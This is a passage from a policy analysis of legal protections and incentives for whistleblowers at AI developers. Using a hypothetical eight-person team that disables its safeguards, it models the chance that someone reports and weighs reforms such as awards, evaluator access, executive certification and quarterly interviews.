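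Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went to an administrative judge. Many lost because the law did not cover them or their report, before anyone had examined the employer's motives. An AI insider therefore has at least as much reason to worry about what to report and to whom as about proving why the company acted.

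These figures are old and cover trucking companies and banks as well as technology companies. They also include meritless complaints, so a low success rate does not by itself show that investigators are unfair. Settlements may give employees much of what they wanted, but the terms are usually secret. Even so, an insider deciding whether to report would find little encouragement in these figures.

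Complaints also take a long time. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA is supposed to finish its investigation within 60 days, but the Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that investigations across OSHA's whistleblower programme took about nine months on average. Either side can then ask for a hearing and appeal. Murray lost his job in 2012 and was facing another trial 13 years later. His experience is extreme, but a developer could train several generations of models during a typical case.

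### What a court can award

Under California's section 1102.5, an employer owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, but this matters less than the other sums available under the law. The research lead fired over a protected disclosure in the earlier example lost $3.4 million in salary and shares. A $10,000 penalty would replace about 0.3% of that.

Private damages can be far larger. A California court can order an employer to pay for lost earnings, emotional distress and the employee's legal fees. An employee can usually add a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, which allows punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Lost shares should count towards the loss if the employee can prove that they would have vested. If the research lead had a 50% chance of winning and would be fully compensated after a win, the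 claim would be worth $1.7 million on average, before any punitive damages. That is over four times what the federal award in the earlier example would be worth if back pay excluded shares.

SB 53 authorises injunctions and legal fees but does not itself list damages. A covered employee whose report also concerned a violation of the law should therefore also sue under section 1102.5.

Even full compensation may not deter a developer. Paying the research lead $3.4 million would cost less than 0.7% of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. A company that expected a report to delay its most valuable model could decide that a lawsuit would cost less than the delay.

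Managers face a more direct threat under Irish law. The employee in Dublin could receive up to five years' pay for unfair dismissal. Retaliating against a whistleblower is also a crime in Ireland, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. The risk of prosecution might deter a chief executive who would be willing to spend the company's money on a settlement.

### Getting back into the room

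Damages compensate a dismissed whistleblower but do not return them to a job where they can see what the company does. If the hypothetical developer dismisses the safety lead for reporting, seven people can still see that the safeguards are off, but each has just learned that reporting can lead to dismissal. An order that reverses the dismissal within weeks would therefore do more for everyone else than a large award three years later.

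Covered employees can seek such an order under SB 53 while their case continues, and California's general whistleblower rules offer other employees the same remedy. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, a lower standard than the employee must meet at trial. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order. The employer may still discipline or dismiss the person for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. In a dispute like OpenAI's, the judge would have to form a view on the point the two sides dispute before seeing most of the evidence.

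An employee in Dublin can seek an interim order, but normally has to apply to the Circuit Court within 21 days of the dismissal. In a Sarbanes-Oxley case, US federal law lets OSHA order a company to take an employee back before a final decision. These orders can be hard to enforce, and in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) a federal appeals court declined to enforce one.

Reinstatement may not work in a team of eight, even when a court orders it. The safety lead would return to work with the people they had accused, and the chief executive could leave the lead out of meetings without formally violating the order. The company might also pay the lead's salary but keep them off the project, arguing that it could not trust them with its most sensitive model. Judges sometimes accept that a working relationship has broken down and award future pay instead of reinstatement. That can be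 fair at an ordinary company, but at the hypothetical developer it would let the chief executive pay to remove one of the few people who can see what the company does.

A useful order would have to cover access as well as employment. The judge could require the company to restore the safety lead's permissions on the project's systems and to explain any later restriction to the court. The company might have real security concerns, and a judge with no technical background could find them hard to assess. But the company could address many of those concerns by logging the safety lead's activity, which would still let the safety lead check whether the safeguards were back on.

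## Estimating whether any of a few insiders will report

A court can only help someone who has already reported. At the invented developer, at least one of eight people would have to decide that reporting was worth the risk. Nobody can predict this precisely, but two simple models show how the size of the group matters. The models differ on whether a report is less likely when the group is small.

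### If each person decides alone

Suppose each of *n* people who know that the safeguards are off reports with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person's chance of reporting, *p*, is 1%, a group of 1,000 will almost certainly produce a report, while a group of eight has only a 7.7% chance. For an even chance of a report, *p* would have to be about 8.3% in the group of eight but only 0.07% in the group of 1,000.

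The law can raise *p* by making reporting safer or more rewarding, and this helps most when the group is small. If a new statute doubled *p* from 1% to 2%, the chance of a report from eight people would rise from 7.7% to 14.9%. Among 1,000 people, the chance would hardly change, because someone would almost certainly have reported even at 1%.

The model assumes that people's decisions are statistically independent. That assumption fails if leaders choose who stays on the project. This can happen even if they don't intend to silence anyone, because a chief executive naturally gives sensitive work to people who have not objected before. Suppose leaders could spot and exclude nine in ten of the people who would report. That would lower *p* to about 0.1%, and the chance of a report from eight people would be 0.8%. Among 1,000 people, the same screening would still leave a 63% chance of a report,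 and leaders can't get to know 1,000 people nearly as well as eight.

Even if *p* averages 8.3%, the chance of at least one report may be lower because the eight people resemble each other. Suppose the chief executive is equally likely to have picked eight loyalists who would never report or eight people who would each report with probability 16.6%. The average is still 8.3%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 50% to 38%. Dependence can also help, because one person who speaks up may encourage the others, but only if they hear about it.

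### If each person waits for someone else

People may also hold back because they hope a colleague will act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but whoever acts ends up worse off than the others. Each player would prefer someone else to do it, and if they all wait, none of them benefits.

Let *b* be the value each person places on someone reporting the danger, and *c* the loss to a person who reports it, with *c* smaller than *b*. Reporting gives a person *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent gives them *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people reports, and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, these two options are equally good for everyone, which happens when the chance that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*. Each person then stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that nobody reports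 is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table gives the chance that nobody reports.

| Cost as a share of benefit (*c*/*b*) | 2 people | 8 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 89% | 90% |

In this model, someone is more likely to report in a small group because each member has fewer colleagues to rely on. A lone witness would always report, since *b* is larger than *c* and nobody else could do it.

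However, the cost of reporting matters much more than the size of the group, and that cost is higher in a small group because a company can identify one of eight people far more easily than one of 1,000. If that raised *c*/*b* from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all eight stayed silent would rise from 45% to 89%. Even an increase to about 0.55 would cancel the small group's advantage, because all eight would then be as likely to stay silent as all 1,000 would be with a *c*/*b* of 0.5.

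The model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits, knows how many others share their concern, and decides without talking to them. The last two assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose only two of the eight object to running the model without safeguards, and *c*/*b* is 0.5. If both know this, the chance that neither reports is 25%. If each wrongly believes that all eight object, each has only a 9% chance of reporting, and the chance that neither does rises to 82%. A contract that forbids people to discuss their concerns would make this mistake more likely.

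Laboratory experiments only partly support the model. Individuals are less likely to volunteer in larger groups, but people generally volunteer more often than the model predicts, and larger groups do not reliably end up without a volunteer more often. The advantage of small groups is therefore less certain than the effect of what an insider stands to lose by reporting.

In this model, the law can reduce *c* through confidentiality and remedies, and raise *b* by giving the authority that receives reports the power to act on them. Staff at frontier developers who answered the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey doubted that the government would act, so staff at these companies may put a low value on *b*. If *c* exceeds *b*, nobody reports. An award larger than *c* would change this, because no insider would then have a reason to wait for someone else to report.

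The first model fits someone who would report out of conscience whatever their colleagues did, and the second fits someone who mainly wants the problem fixed. The eight may include both kinds of people. The values of *p* and *c* have to come from evidence about how people behave.

### Who reveals wrongdoing in practice

Estimates of *p* vary widely with the kind of wrongdoing. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites a 2011 survey in which 65% of American workers who had seen wrongdoing said they reported it. At that rate, the chance that eight people would all stay silent is about 1 in 4,000. But the survey covered every kind of wrongdoing, and telling a manager about a colleague's false expenses is much easier than telling the Attorney General about the chief executive. Even with the easier cases included, 22% of those who reported said they experienced retaliation,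 and 46% of those who stayed silent gave fear of it as a reason.

Large frauds are a closer comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked weak, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, journalists in 13%, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

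These figures may understate how often employees expose fraud, because the study would credit a journalist whom an employee had secretly tipped off. If ten employees knew about each fraud and one spoke up in 17% of cases, the chance that any particular employee would report was under 2%. The figures cover only frauds that came to light, and including undiscovered ones would lower that chance further.

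Among employees who gave their names, 82% said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. The 82% represents only about 17 people, because Dyck and colleagues examined 27 employee cases and the employee had concealed their identity in more than a third of them (the paper gives 37% in one passage and 45% in another). It is still much higher than the 22% in the survey of ordinary workers, probably because exposing a major fraud does a company far more damage.

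More recent figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Of the tips, 55% came from employees and only 14% were anonymous.

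People commit these frauds against their own employer, so management usually wants to hear about them, whereas the invented developer's management already knows what it has done. A finding about senior staff is more relevant. Frauds by owners and executives typically went undetected for 23 months, compared with eight months for frauds by other employees. Executives can override the checks that would catch somebody more junior, and staff may be more afraid to report them. People who did not use a formal reporting system most often told their direct supervisor. At the invented developer, the research leads' supervisor is probably the chief executive.

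### How far the evidence applies to eight people

More than a third of the employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues concealed their identity, which is much easier at a company with thousands of staff than among a few insiders, so this part of the evidence carries over least well. If 37% of potential reporters would stay silent because they could not hide, a *p* of 1% would fall to 0.63%, and the chance that at least one of eight people reported would fall from 7.7% to 4.9%.

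The evidence also differs. An accounting fraud usually leaves false figures that an investigator can compare with real ones, and investors have usually lost money. Running a model without its safeguards may not have harmed anyone yet, and the eight may sincerely disagree about how dangerous it is. They would more easily agree that the company had broken its published framework, so a duty to follow that framework may make people more willing to report as well as giving them legal protection.

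Employees were less likely to have revealed a fraud in industries where companies had more layers of management, perhaps because junior staff could see less of what executives did. This finding is more encouraging for a small team, because a group of eight has few layers and everyone in it already knows the important fact.

### Whether protection or money makes people report

Stronger legal protection does not always produce more reports. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds from before and after the accounting scandals that led Congress to pass Sarbanes-Oxley. The share revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, but they found no evidence that the act's new protection for employees had any effect. Their data ended in 2004, when the protection was about two years old and few employees had seen it tested in court. The result is therefore weak evidence that protection fails, but it suggests that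 passing a law is not enough to change behaviour quickly.

The same study found stronger evidence that money encourages employees to report. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of what it recovers. Such claims are especially common in health care, where the government pays for much of the treatment. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had. But health-care workers may differ from other employees in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how strongly they feel about harm to patients.

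Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing, which matters more than detecting it if the harm could be catastrophic. Chicago Booth describes research by Lee, who found that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's award programme had a similar effect. Congress strengthened protection against retaliation when it created that programme, so money may not explain all of the programme's effect.

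An AI developer's chief executive who believed that any of eight insiders could get rich by reporting might leave the safeguards on. But the same worry might equally lead the executive to cut the number of insiders from eight to four.

### How awards work

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to successful enforcement, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected, and if several people qualify, they share it. A person can report anonymously through a lawyer but must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them.

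The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That is an average of about $2.4 million each. It awarded $60 million to 48 people the year before, and around $600 million in 2023. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, describes the SEC as still "more stingy" than it used to be.

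An insider would be unwise to count on an award. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that the SEC received about 26,000 tips in the year to September 2026, or 400 for every person who received an award. That ratio overstates the odds against a serious reporter, because awards relate to tips from earlier years and some people send enormous numbers of tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to two individuals. But the SEC also refused awards to 275 applicants, often because its staff had not used their information.

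Awards depend on how much the SEC collects, however useful the report was. One person in 2025 explained complicated transactions, identified important witnesses and saved investigators considerable time. The SEC approved an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected any money from the wrongdoers. Future awards may also be smaller because the SEC is imposing fewer sanctions. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the year to September 2026, the lowest annual total since at least 2018, according to National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026).

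Suppose the SEC fined the invented developer $10 million for lying to investors about its safeguards, and collected all of it. The largest possible award would be 30%, or $3 million. The SEC presumes that it should pay the maximum when that is no more than $5 million, unless the reporter took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal channel. Even the full award would be less than the $3.4 million in salary and shares that the dismissed research lead lost in the earlier example, and it might arrive years later. Two research leads who reported together would have to divide it.

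The False Claims Act instead lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* action. The government can take over the case, and the person who brought it usually receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery. Dyck and colleagues found three completed cases in their sample, with awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Some cases took as long as ten years, and people who exposed smaller frauds would have received much less. Someone at the invented developer could bring this kind of case only if the company had also defrauded a federal agency.

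None of this rewards the report that would do the most good in the invented case. If the safety lead warned the Attorney General and the company switched the safeguards back on, there might be no fine to share. SB 53 offers no award, and even a 30% share of its maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can be far larger, but neither that act nor the whistleblower directive gives reporters a share. Someone who sees a danger before anyone is hurt therefore has much less financial reason to report than someone who discovers that the company overcharged the government.

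### Insiders who took part

Most members of a small project have probably contributed to whatever it did wrong. At the invented developer, the chief executive gave the order, a research lead switched off the safeguards, the contractor's engineer changed the code, and the head of security kept the project secret. Each may worry that reporting would expose their own conduct.

The SEC can pay someone who took part in the misconduct, but it may pay them less. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the reporter had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. When calculating an award, the SEC also excludes any sanction the reporter has to pay, and any sanction on the company that rests mainly on conduct the reporter directed, planned or initiated. The chief executive would therefore probably receive nothing for reporting a lie they had told investors, while a research lead who had only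 gone along with it might receive a smaller share. Anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case receives nothing. The False Claims Act also lets a court reduce the share of someone who planned and initiated the fraud, and gives nothing to anyone convicted for their part in it.

The SEC generally does not pay compliance staff for information they learned through their work, or company officers for what others reported to them. It makes exceptions, including when the person reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or when 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally. If the SEC regarded the safety lead's job as compliance, they might need one of these exceptions to be paid.

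A whistleblower award does not give immunity from prosecution, and the EU directive does not excuse a reporter's earlier wrongdoing. A research lead who had signed a false statement to investors should therefore speak to a lawyer before reporting. The lawyer may be able to negotiate with prosecutors before revealing the client's name.

Fear of liability can also be a reason to report. It seems to have motivated employees in 35% of the cases that Dyck and colleagues examined, more often than the prospect of a *qui tam* award did. SB 53 provides little such motivation because its penalties fall on the company. The research lead who switched off the safeguards would owe the state nothing under chapter 25.1, so they would have less to fear from either reporting or staying silent.

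Competition law instead gives insiders a reason to be the first to report. Like the invented developer's project, a price-fixing cartel usually has few members, and all of them are guilty. The US Justice Department offers not to prosecute the first person to confess and cooperate fully, provided they come forward before the department knows about the cartel, did not force others to join and were not its leader. In the volunteer's dilemma, each person does best if somebody else reports. Leniency for the first reporter makes that the worst outcome, because those who waited can still go to prison.

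This would do little for the eight under current law. The offer works because price-fixing is a crime and participants fear prison, but switching off safeguards in breach of a framework exposes only the developer to a civil penalty. If investors or customers had also been defrauded, an early reporter would gain more by cooperating, though prosecutors would decide how much.

Section 1102.5 contains no exception for employees who helped to break the law they reported, so taking part does not by itself remove their protection from retaliation. The company could claim that it dismissed the research lead for switching off the safeguards, but a court would find this hard to believe if the chief executive who gave the order had kept their job.

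### Objections to paying for reports

Critics say that large rewards encourage people to make false or trivial accusations. Dyck and colleagues tested this and found that a smaller proportion of shareholder lawsuits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in health care, where rewards are most available, than elsewhere. This does not rule out weak tips, because they rarely become lawsuits. An inaccurate tip normally earns nothing, but officials still have to read it, and that work may be growing. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge in tips, some of which may lead to "compelling" cases. An office with few people who understand AI could miss a serious warning from one of the eight among thousands of fluent but empty tips.

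Employers object that rewards encourage staff to bypass the internal channel, so the company never gets to correct a mistake. The SEC has partly answered this by allowing larger awards for people who report internally first. But to qualify, the safety lead would have to tell the chief executive before telling the regulator, and could lose their protection under Dodd-Frank by doing so.

Basing an award on a percentage of the fine can also encourage delay. Fines often grow as misconduct continues, so an insider might get a larger award by waiting until the company has misled more investors. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, but it can do so only when it knows how long the person waited. This objection is more serious for AI dangers than for accounting fraud, where delay costs investors money, because a few more months without safeguards could lead to an irreversible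 disaster.

Rewards may also damage trust within the team. If eight people know that any one of them could earn millions by reporting, they may stop writing down or discussing their doubts, and some might copy more secret files than a regulator needs. This is a weak argument against paying, since the company already has an interest in discouraging written criticism, but the risk of excessive copying is a good reason to require that reporters take only what they need.

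Finally, the company's lawyers can tell a jury that a witness is lying for money. At a bank with hundreds of employees, investigators could look for other witnesses who had nothing to gain. Among eight people, most of them implicated and all eligible for a share, there might be no such witness. Access logs or a memo showing that the safeguards were off would make the safety lead's report much stronger, because no one would have to take the safety lead's word for it.

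## Designing protections for a company with few witnesses

Lawmakers could make it safer for each of the eight to report, or they could set up checks that would discover the safeguards were missing even if nobody reported it. Most published proposals take the first approach. The most detailed come from AIWI and CARMA, the two organisations that have suggested amendments to S. 1792.

### Protecting everyone who has access

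The amendments, set out by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect everyone who has access under a written agreement. They would also treat an organisation as an employer if a written contract lets it influence the person's work for the developer, even if it does not pay them. The invented developer could then no longer remove the contractor's engineer from the project, or end the outside evaluator's access, because of a protected disclosure.

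Evaluators can see misconduct that staff may miss or have reason to ignore. Gitau and colleagues give the examples of a developer reporting only its favourable test results, or setting up a test to understate what a model can do. They also point out that Congress has had to correct a narrow definition before. Senators who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley protections complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

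Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, would go further and cover directors, former staff, job applicants, people who help a reporter, and people whom the employer wrongly suspects of reporting. They would also protect "duty speech", meaning warnings people give as part of their job. Without that rule, the invented developer could argue that the safety lead's objection was routine work and not a disclosure.

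The first model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect of a wider definition. Suppose each person with legal protection has a 2% chance of reporting, and each person without it has a 1% chance. If only the engineer and the evaluator lack protection, the chance of at least one report is 13%. Protecting both raises it only to 15%. But the evaluator's profession is exposing problems, and if protection raised the evaluator's chance of reporting to 20%, the group's chance would be 31%.

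The main risk of protecting outside evaluators is that developers would invite fewer of them. SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation, so a developer worried about what evaluators might report could stop using them. Legislators who protect evaluators should therefore also require developers to use them.

A separate change would let staff report to evaluators. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter proposed something similar, with an independent expert body as one of the recipients. This change would have mattered to Tomek Korbak, who says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. Evaluators can understand a technical warning faster than most officials can, but they have no power to order a company to restore its safeguards. The law would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, perhaps through a public register. Otherwise, an employee could give a model's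 design to a competitor's consultant and claim it was a safety report.

AIWI and CARMA disagree on whether the law should protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, writing in the same month, advise against it because no American law has done this, although both also worked on the amendments. They probably disagree about what Congress would accept. For the eight, public disclosure matters most if the authorities do nothing, and the EU's directive shows that a law can limit protection to such cases.

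### The evaluators whom companies have promised to admit

Some developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight.

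Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers in the one-page accord: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test. Neither account mentions any protection for an auditor who reports misconduct, and because the accord is voluntary, it could not give the auditor a right to sue anyway.

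Anthropic published its terms for METR in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

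METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, since a firm that sells Claude to its clients would lose money by reporting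 that Claude was dangerous.

These contracts protect an evaluator's ability to publish better than they protect the evaluator from retaliation. If a METR researcher found that Anthropic had broken its framework, METR could publish the finding. But the reported terms do not stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement afterwards, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. S. 1792 would cover only evaluators whom the developer pays, so the most financially independent evaluators would get the least from it. Federal trade-secret law would still protect a METR researcher who confidentially told an official about a suspected violation.

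Staff who talk to evaluators are in a slightly better position than before. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That would make it hard for Anthropic to call such a conversation a breach of confidentiality, but the conversation is still not a protected disclosure, because SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient.

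*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days after signing the accord. The piece says that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. OpenAI disputes that reason, but the timing shows why a company that promises to admit evaluators should also have written rules on what staff may tell them.

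Another objection is that six people are too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This is a fair criticism at a company with thousands of staff. But at the invented developer, six evaluators with access to the project would raise the number of witnesses from eight to 14. They would help only if the company told them the project existed, and a chief executive who was hiding it could leave them off the access list.

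### Banning searches and presuming retaliation

SB 53 does not stop the chief executive from trying to identify a whistleblower. Japan's revised Whistleblower Protection Act, which took effect on 1 December 2026, forbids employers to try to do so without a legitimate reason. An American law could copy this rule. For cases of suspected theft, it could let an investigator who does not answer to anyone accused in the report decide whether a search is justified.

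The ban would be difficult to enforce. Japan attached no criminal penalty to it, and a company could describe almost any search as a security investigation. A developer already records who opens its files, so the law could also require it, at very little cost, to record who searches those records and why, and to keep that second log for the authority. In a group of eight, however, the chief executive may be able to guess correctly who made the report without opening any logs, which no law can forbid.

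The law can make it risky for a company to act on its guess about who reported it. Gitau and colleagues propose adding California's 90-day presumption of retaliation to S. 1792. Under that rule, a company that dismissed its safety lead two months after a report because it no longer trusted them would have to produce evidence of another reason for the dismissal.

A 90-day presumption of retaliation is too short if it begins with the report. The EU's AI Office allows itself three months to give feedback, so a company might first hear of a confidential report after the presumption had expired. Japan's new law presumes retaliation for a year after a report and, if the reporter went outside the company, counts the year from when the employer learned of it. That is a better rule for an investigation that takes months. An employer could still wait 13 months to retaliate, but by then the authority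 could have acted on the report.

A long presumption also has drawbacks. Someone who expected to lose their job for poor work could make a report to gain protection, and a developer might hesitate to remove a person who really was careless with the model's weights. The company could limit the harm by suspending that person's access but keeping them on full pay while a court considered its evidence.

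The proposed penalties are much larger than California's. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, so the maximum would be at least $5 million for any company that meets SB 53's revenue test. A manager who intentionally retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had warned of a substantial and specific danger. The prison terms would matter more at a developer with no sales, which would pay almost nothing under the revenue formula. Gitau and colleagues also want the law to specify that back pay includes shares, which would settle the question that the research lead's award depended on in the earlier example.

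A company has a different kind of hold over employees whose visas it sponsors. A research lead on an H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor or leave the country. The amendments would count withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation if it was a response to a report. They would also let a worker who showed credible evidence stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint was pending. But the Department of Homeland Security would judge the evidence, and a worker who had embarrassed a company close to the government might not trust the department.

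### Placing the duty on the company

All these reforms still depend on one of the eight deciding to speak. Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people, because a developer does not have to report a specific danger it discovers until somebody is hurt. An employee who knows about the danger has to choose between protecting their career and protecting the public.

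In some other industries, the law requires the company itself to report hazards. American manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may pose a substantial hazard, even if it has injured nobody. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first individuals convicted of this crime.

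Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September that would apply a similar duty to some AI companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), large suppliers of AI to the Defense Department would have 72 hours to report any development that presented an acute national security risk. They would also have to describe their security measures and any incidents, and recertify that information at least every 90 days. The bill is mainly about theft and sabotage, and Banks says it would help stop "insider threats". A company could respond by watching its few insiders more closely, so the bill should say that reporting to an authority is not an insider threat.

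A developer that has secretly broken its framework would probably ignore a duty to report as well. The duty becomes more effective when a particular person has to sign the report. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. An AI law could require the chief executive and the head of security to certify every quarter that the framework's safeguards had been running on every model in use, including models used only inside the company.

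The chief executive of the hypothetical developer would then have to admit that the safeguards were off, switch them back on, or commit a crime. A cautious chief executive would probably ask the research leads and the safety lead for signed statements first. Each would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and refusing takes less initiative than contacting the Attorney General.

The chief executive could replace anyone who refused to sign. Securities law addresses a similar risk by requiring a listed company that changes its auditor to tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement. The outgoing auditor must state in a letter whether the company's account is correct. If the hypothetical developer had to do the same whenever it replaced a signatory, the dismissal would alert the authority.

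Personal certification has failed before. In 2003 prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the health-care company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but the jury acquitted him. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. A developer could also have a junior officer with no authority over the project sign. The law should therefore specify which positions must sign, and it should not accept "to the best of my knowledge" from an executive who deliberately avoided asking.

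### Interviewing all eight

An authority could also question every insider on a fixed schedule, so that none of them would have to come forward. American workplace safety inspectors can already question employees privately. NDTV reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. In 2025, METR used interviews with key Anthropic employees when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports.

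At the invented developer, the authority would interview everyone with access to the project once a quarter, with no manager or company lawyer present. Each interview would last exactly an hour, regardless of how much the person had to say. The interviewer would ask everyone the same questions, starting with whether the safeguards in the framework were running.

All eight would speak to the authority in the same week, so the schedule would remove the kind of timing evidence that pointed to the safety lead in the earlier example. If the authority had further questions for one of them, it would have to re-interview all eight.

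A direct question changes the insider's choice as well. Insiders break no law by never contacting a regulator, but if a federal official questions them, they can go to prison for up to five years for knowingly lying about an important fact. A state that ran the interviews would need a similar law. The research lead who switched off the safeguards might refuse to answer for fear of prosecution, so the authority should be able to offer immunity.

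Some or all of the eight might still lie. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are off. If the safeguards are on, everyone truthfully says so. If they are off, what the authority hears depends on how likely each person is to admit it and on whether the company has coached them.

| If the safeguards are off | Chance that at least one of the eight admits it | Authority's estimate that they are off after eight denials |
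|---|---|---|
| Each has a 30% chance of admitting it | 94% | 1% |
| Each has a 10% chance of admitting it | 57% | 10% |
| The same 10%, but an even chance that the company has coached all eight to lie | 28% | 15% |
| The company has certainly coached all eight to lie | 0% | 20% |

The last two rows show the main weakness of interviews. If there is an even chance that coaching has worked on everyone, eight denials lower the authority's estimate only from 20% to 15%. An official who treated those denials as proof of safety would be worse off than one who had never asked. Repeating the interviews every quarter would not solve this, because a group that has lied once can lie again, and each member would then also have an earlier lie to hide.

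The interviewer can make coaching harder by asking about details. People can easily agree to say that the safeguards are on, but they will find it harder to agree in advance on which screen shows the safeguards' status, who last changed the settings, and what happened the last time the safeguards blocked something. Answers that differ on these points, or that repeat the same phrases, would justify an inspection but would not prove anything, since honest people also misremember and colleagues often use the same words.

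The company could also leave people off the list, so the authority should compare the list with the access logs. It should include anyone who has left the project since the previous round, because former members may have less reason to lie.

This is a rare case in which the group's small size helps the regulator. Interviewing eight people for an hour every quarter takes 32 hours a year. Doing the same for Anthropic's 5,300 employees would take 21,200 hours, so the authority would have to interview a sample.

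### Making one report enough

If only one of the eight tells the truth, the authority needs a way to find out which account is right, such as examining records that the company cannot alter. Useful records would show which model was running, which safeguards were on, who changed them, and when.

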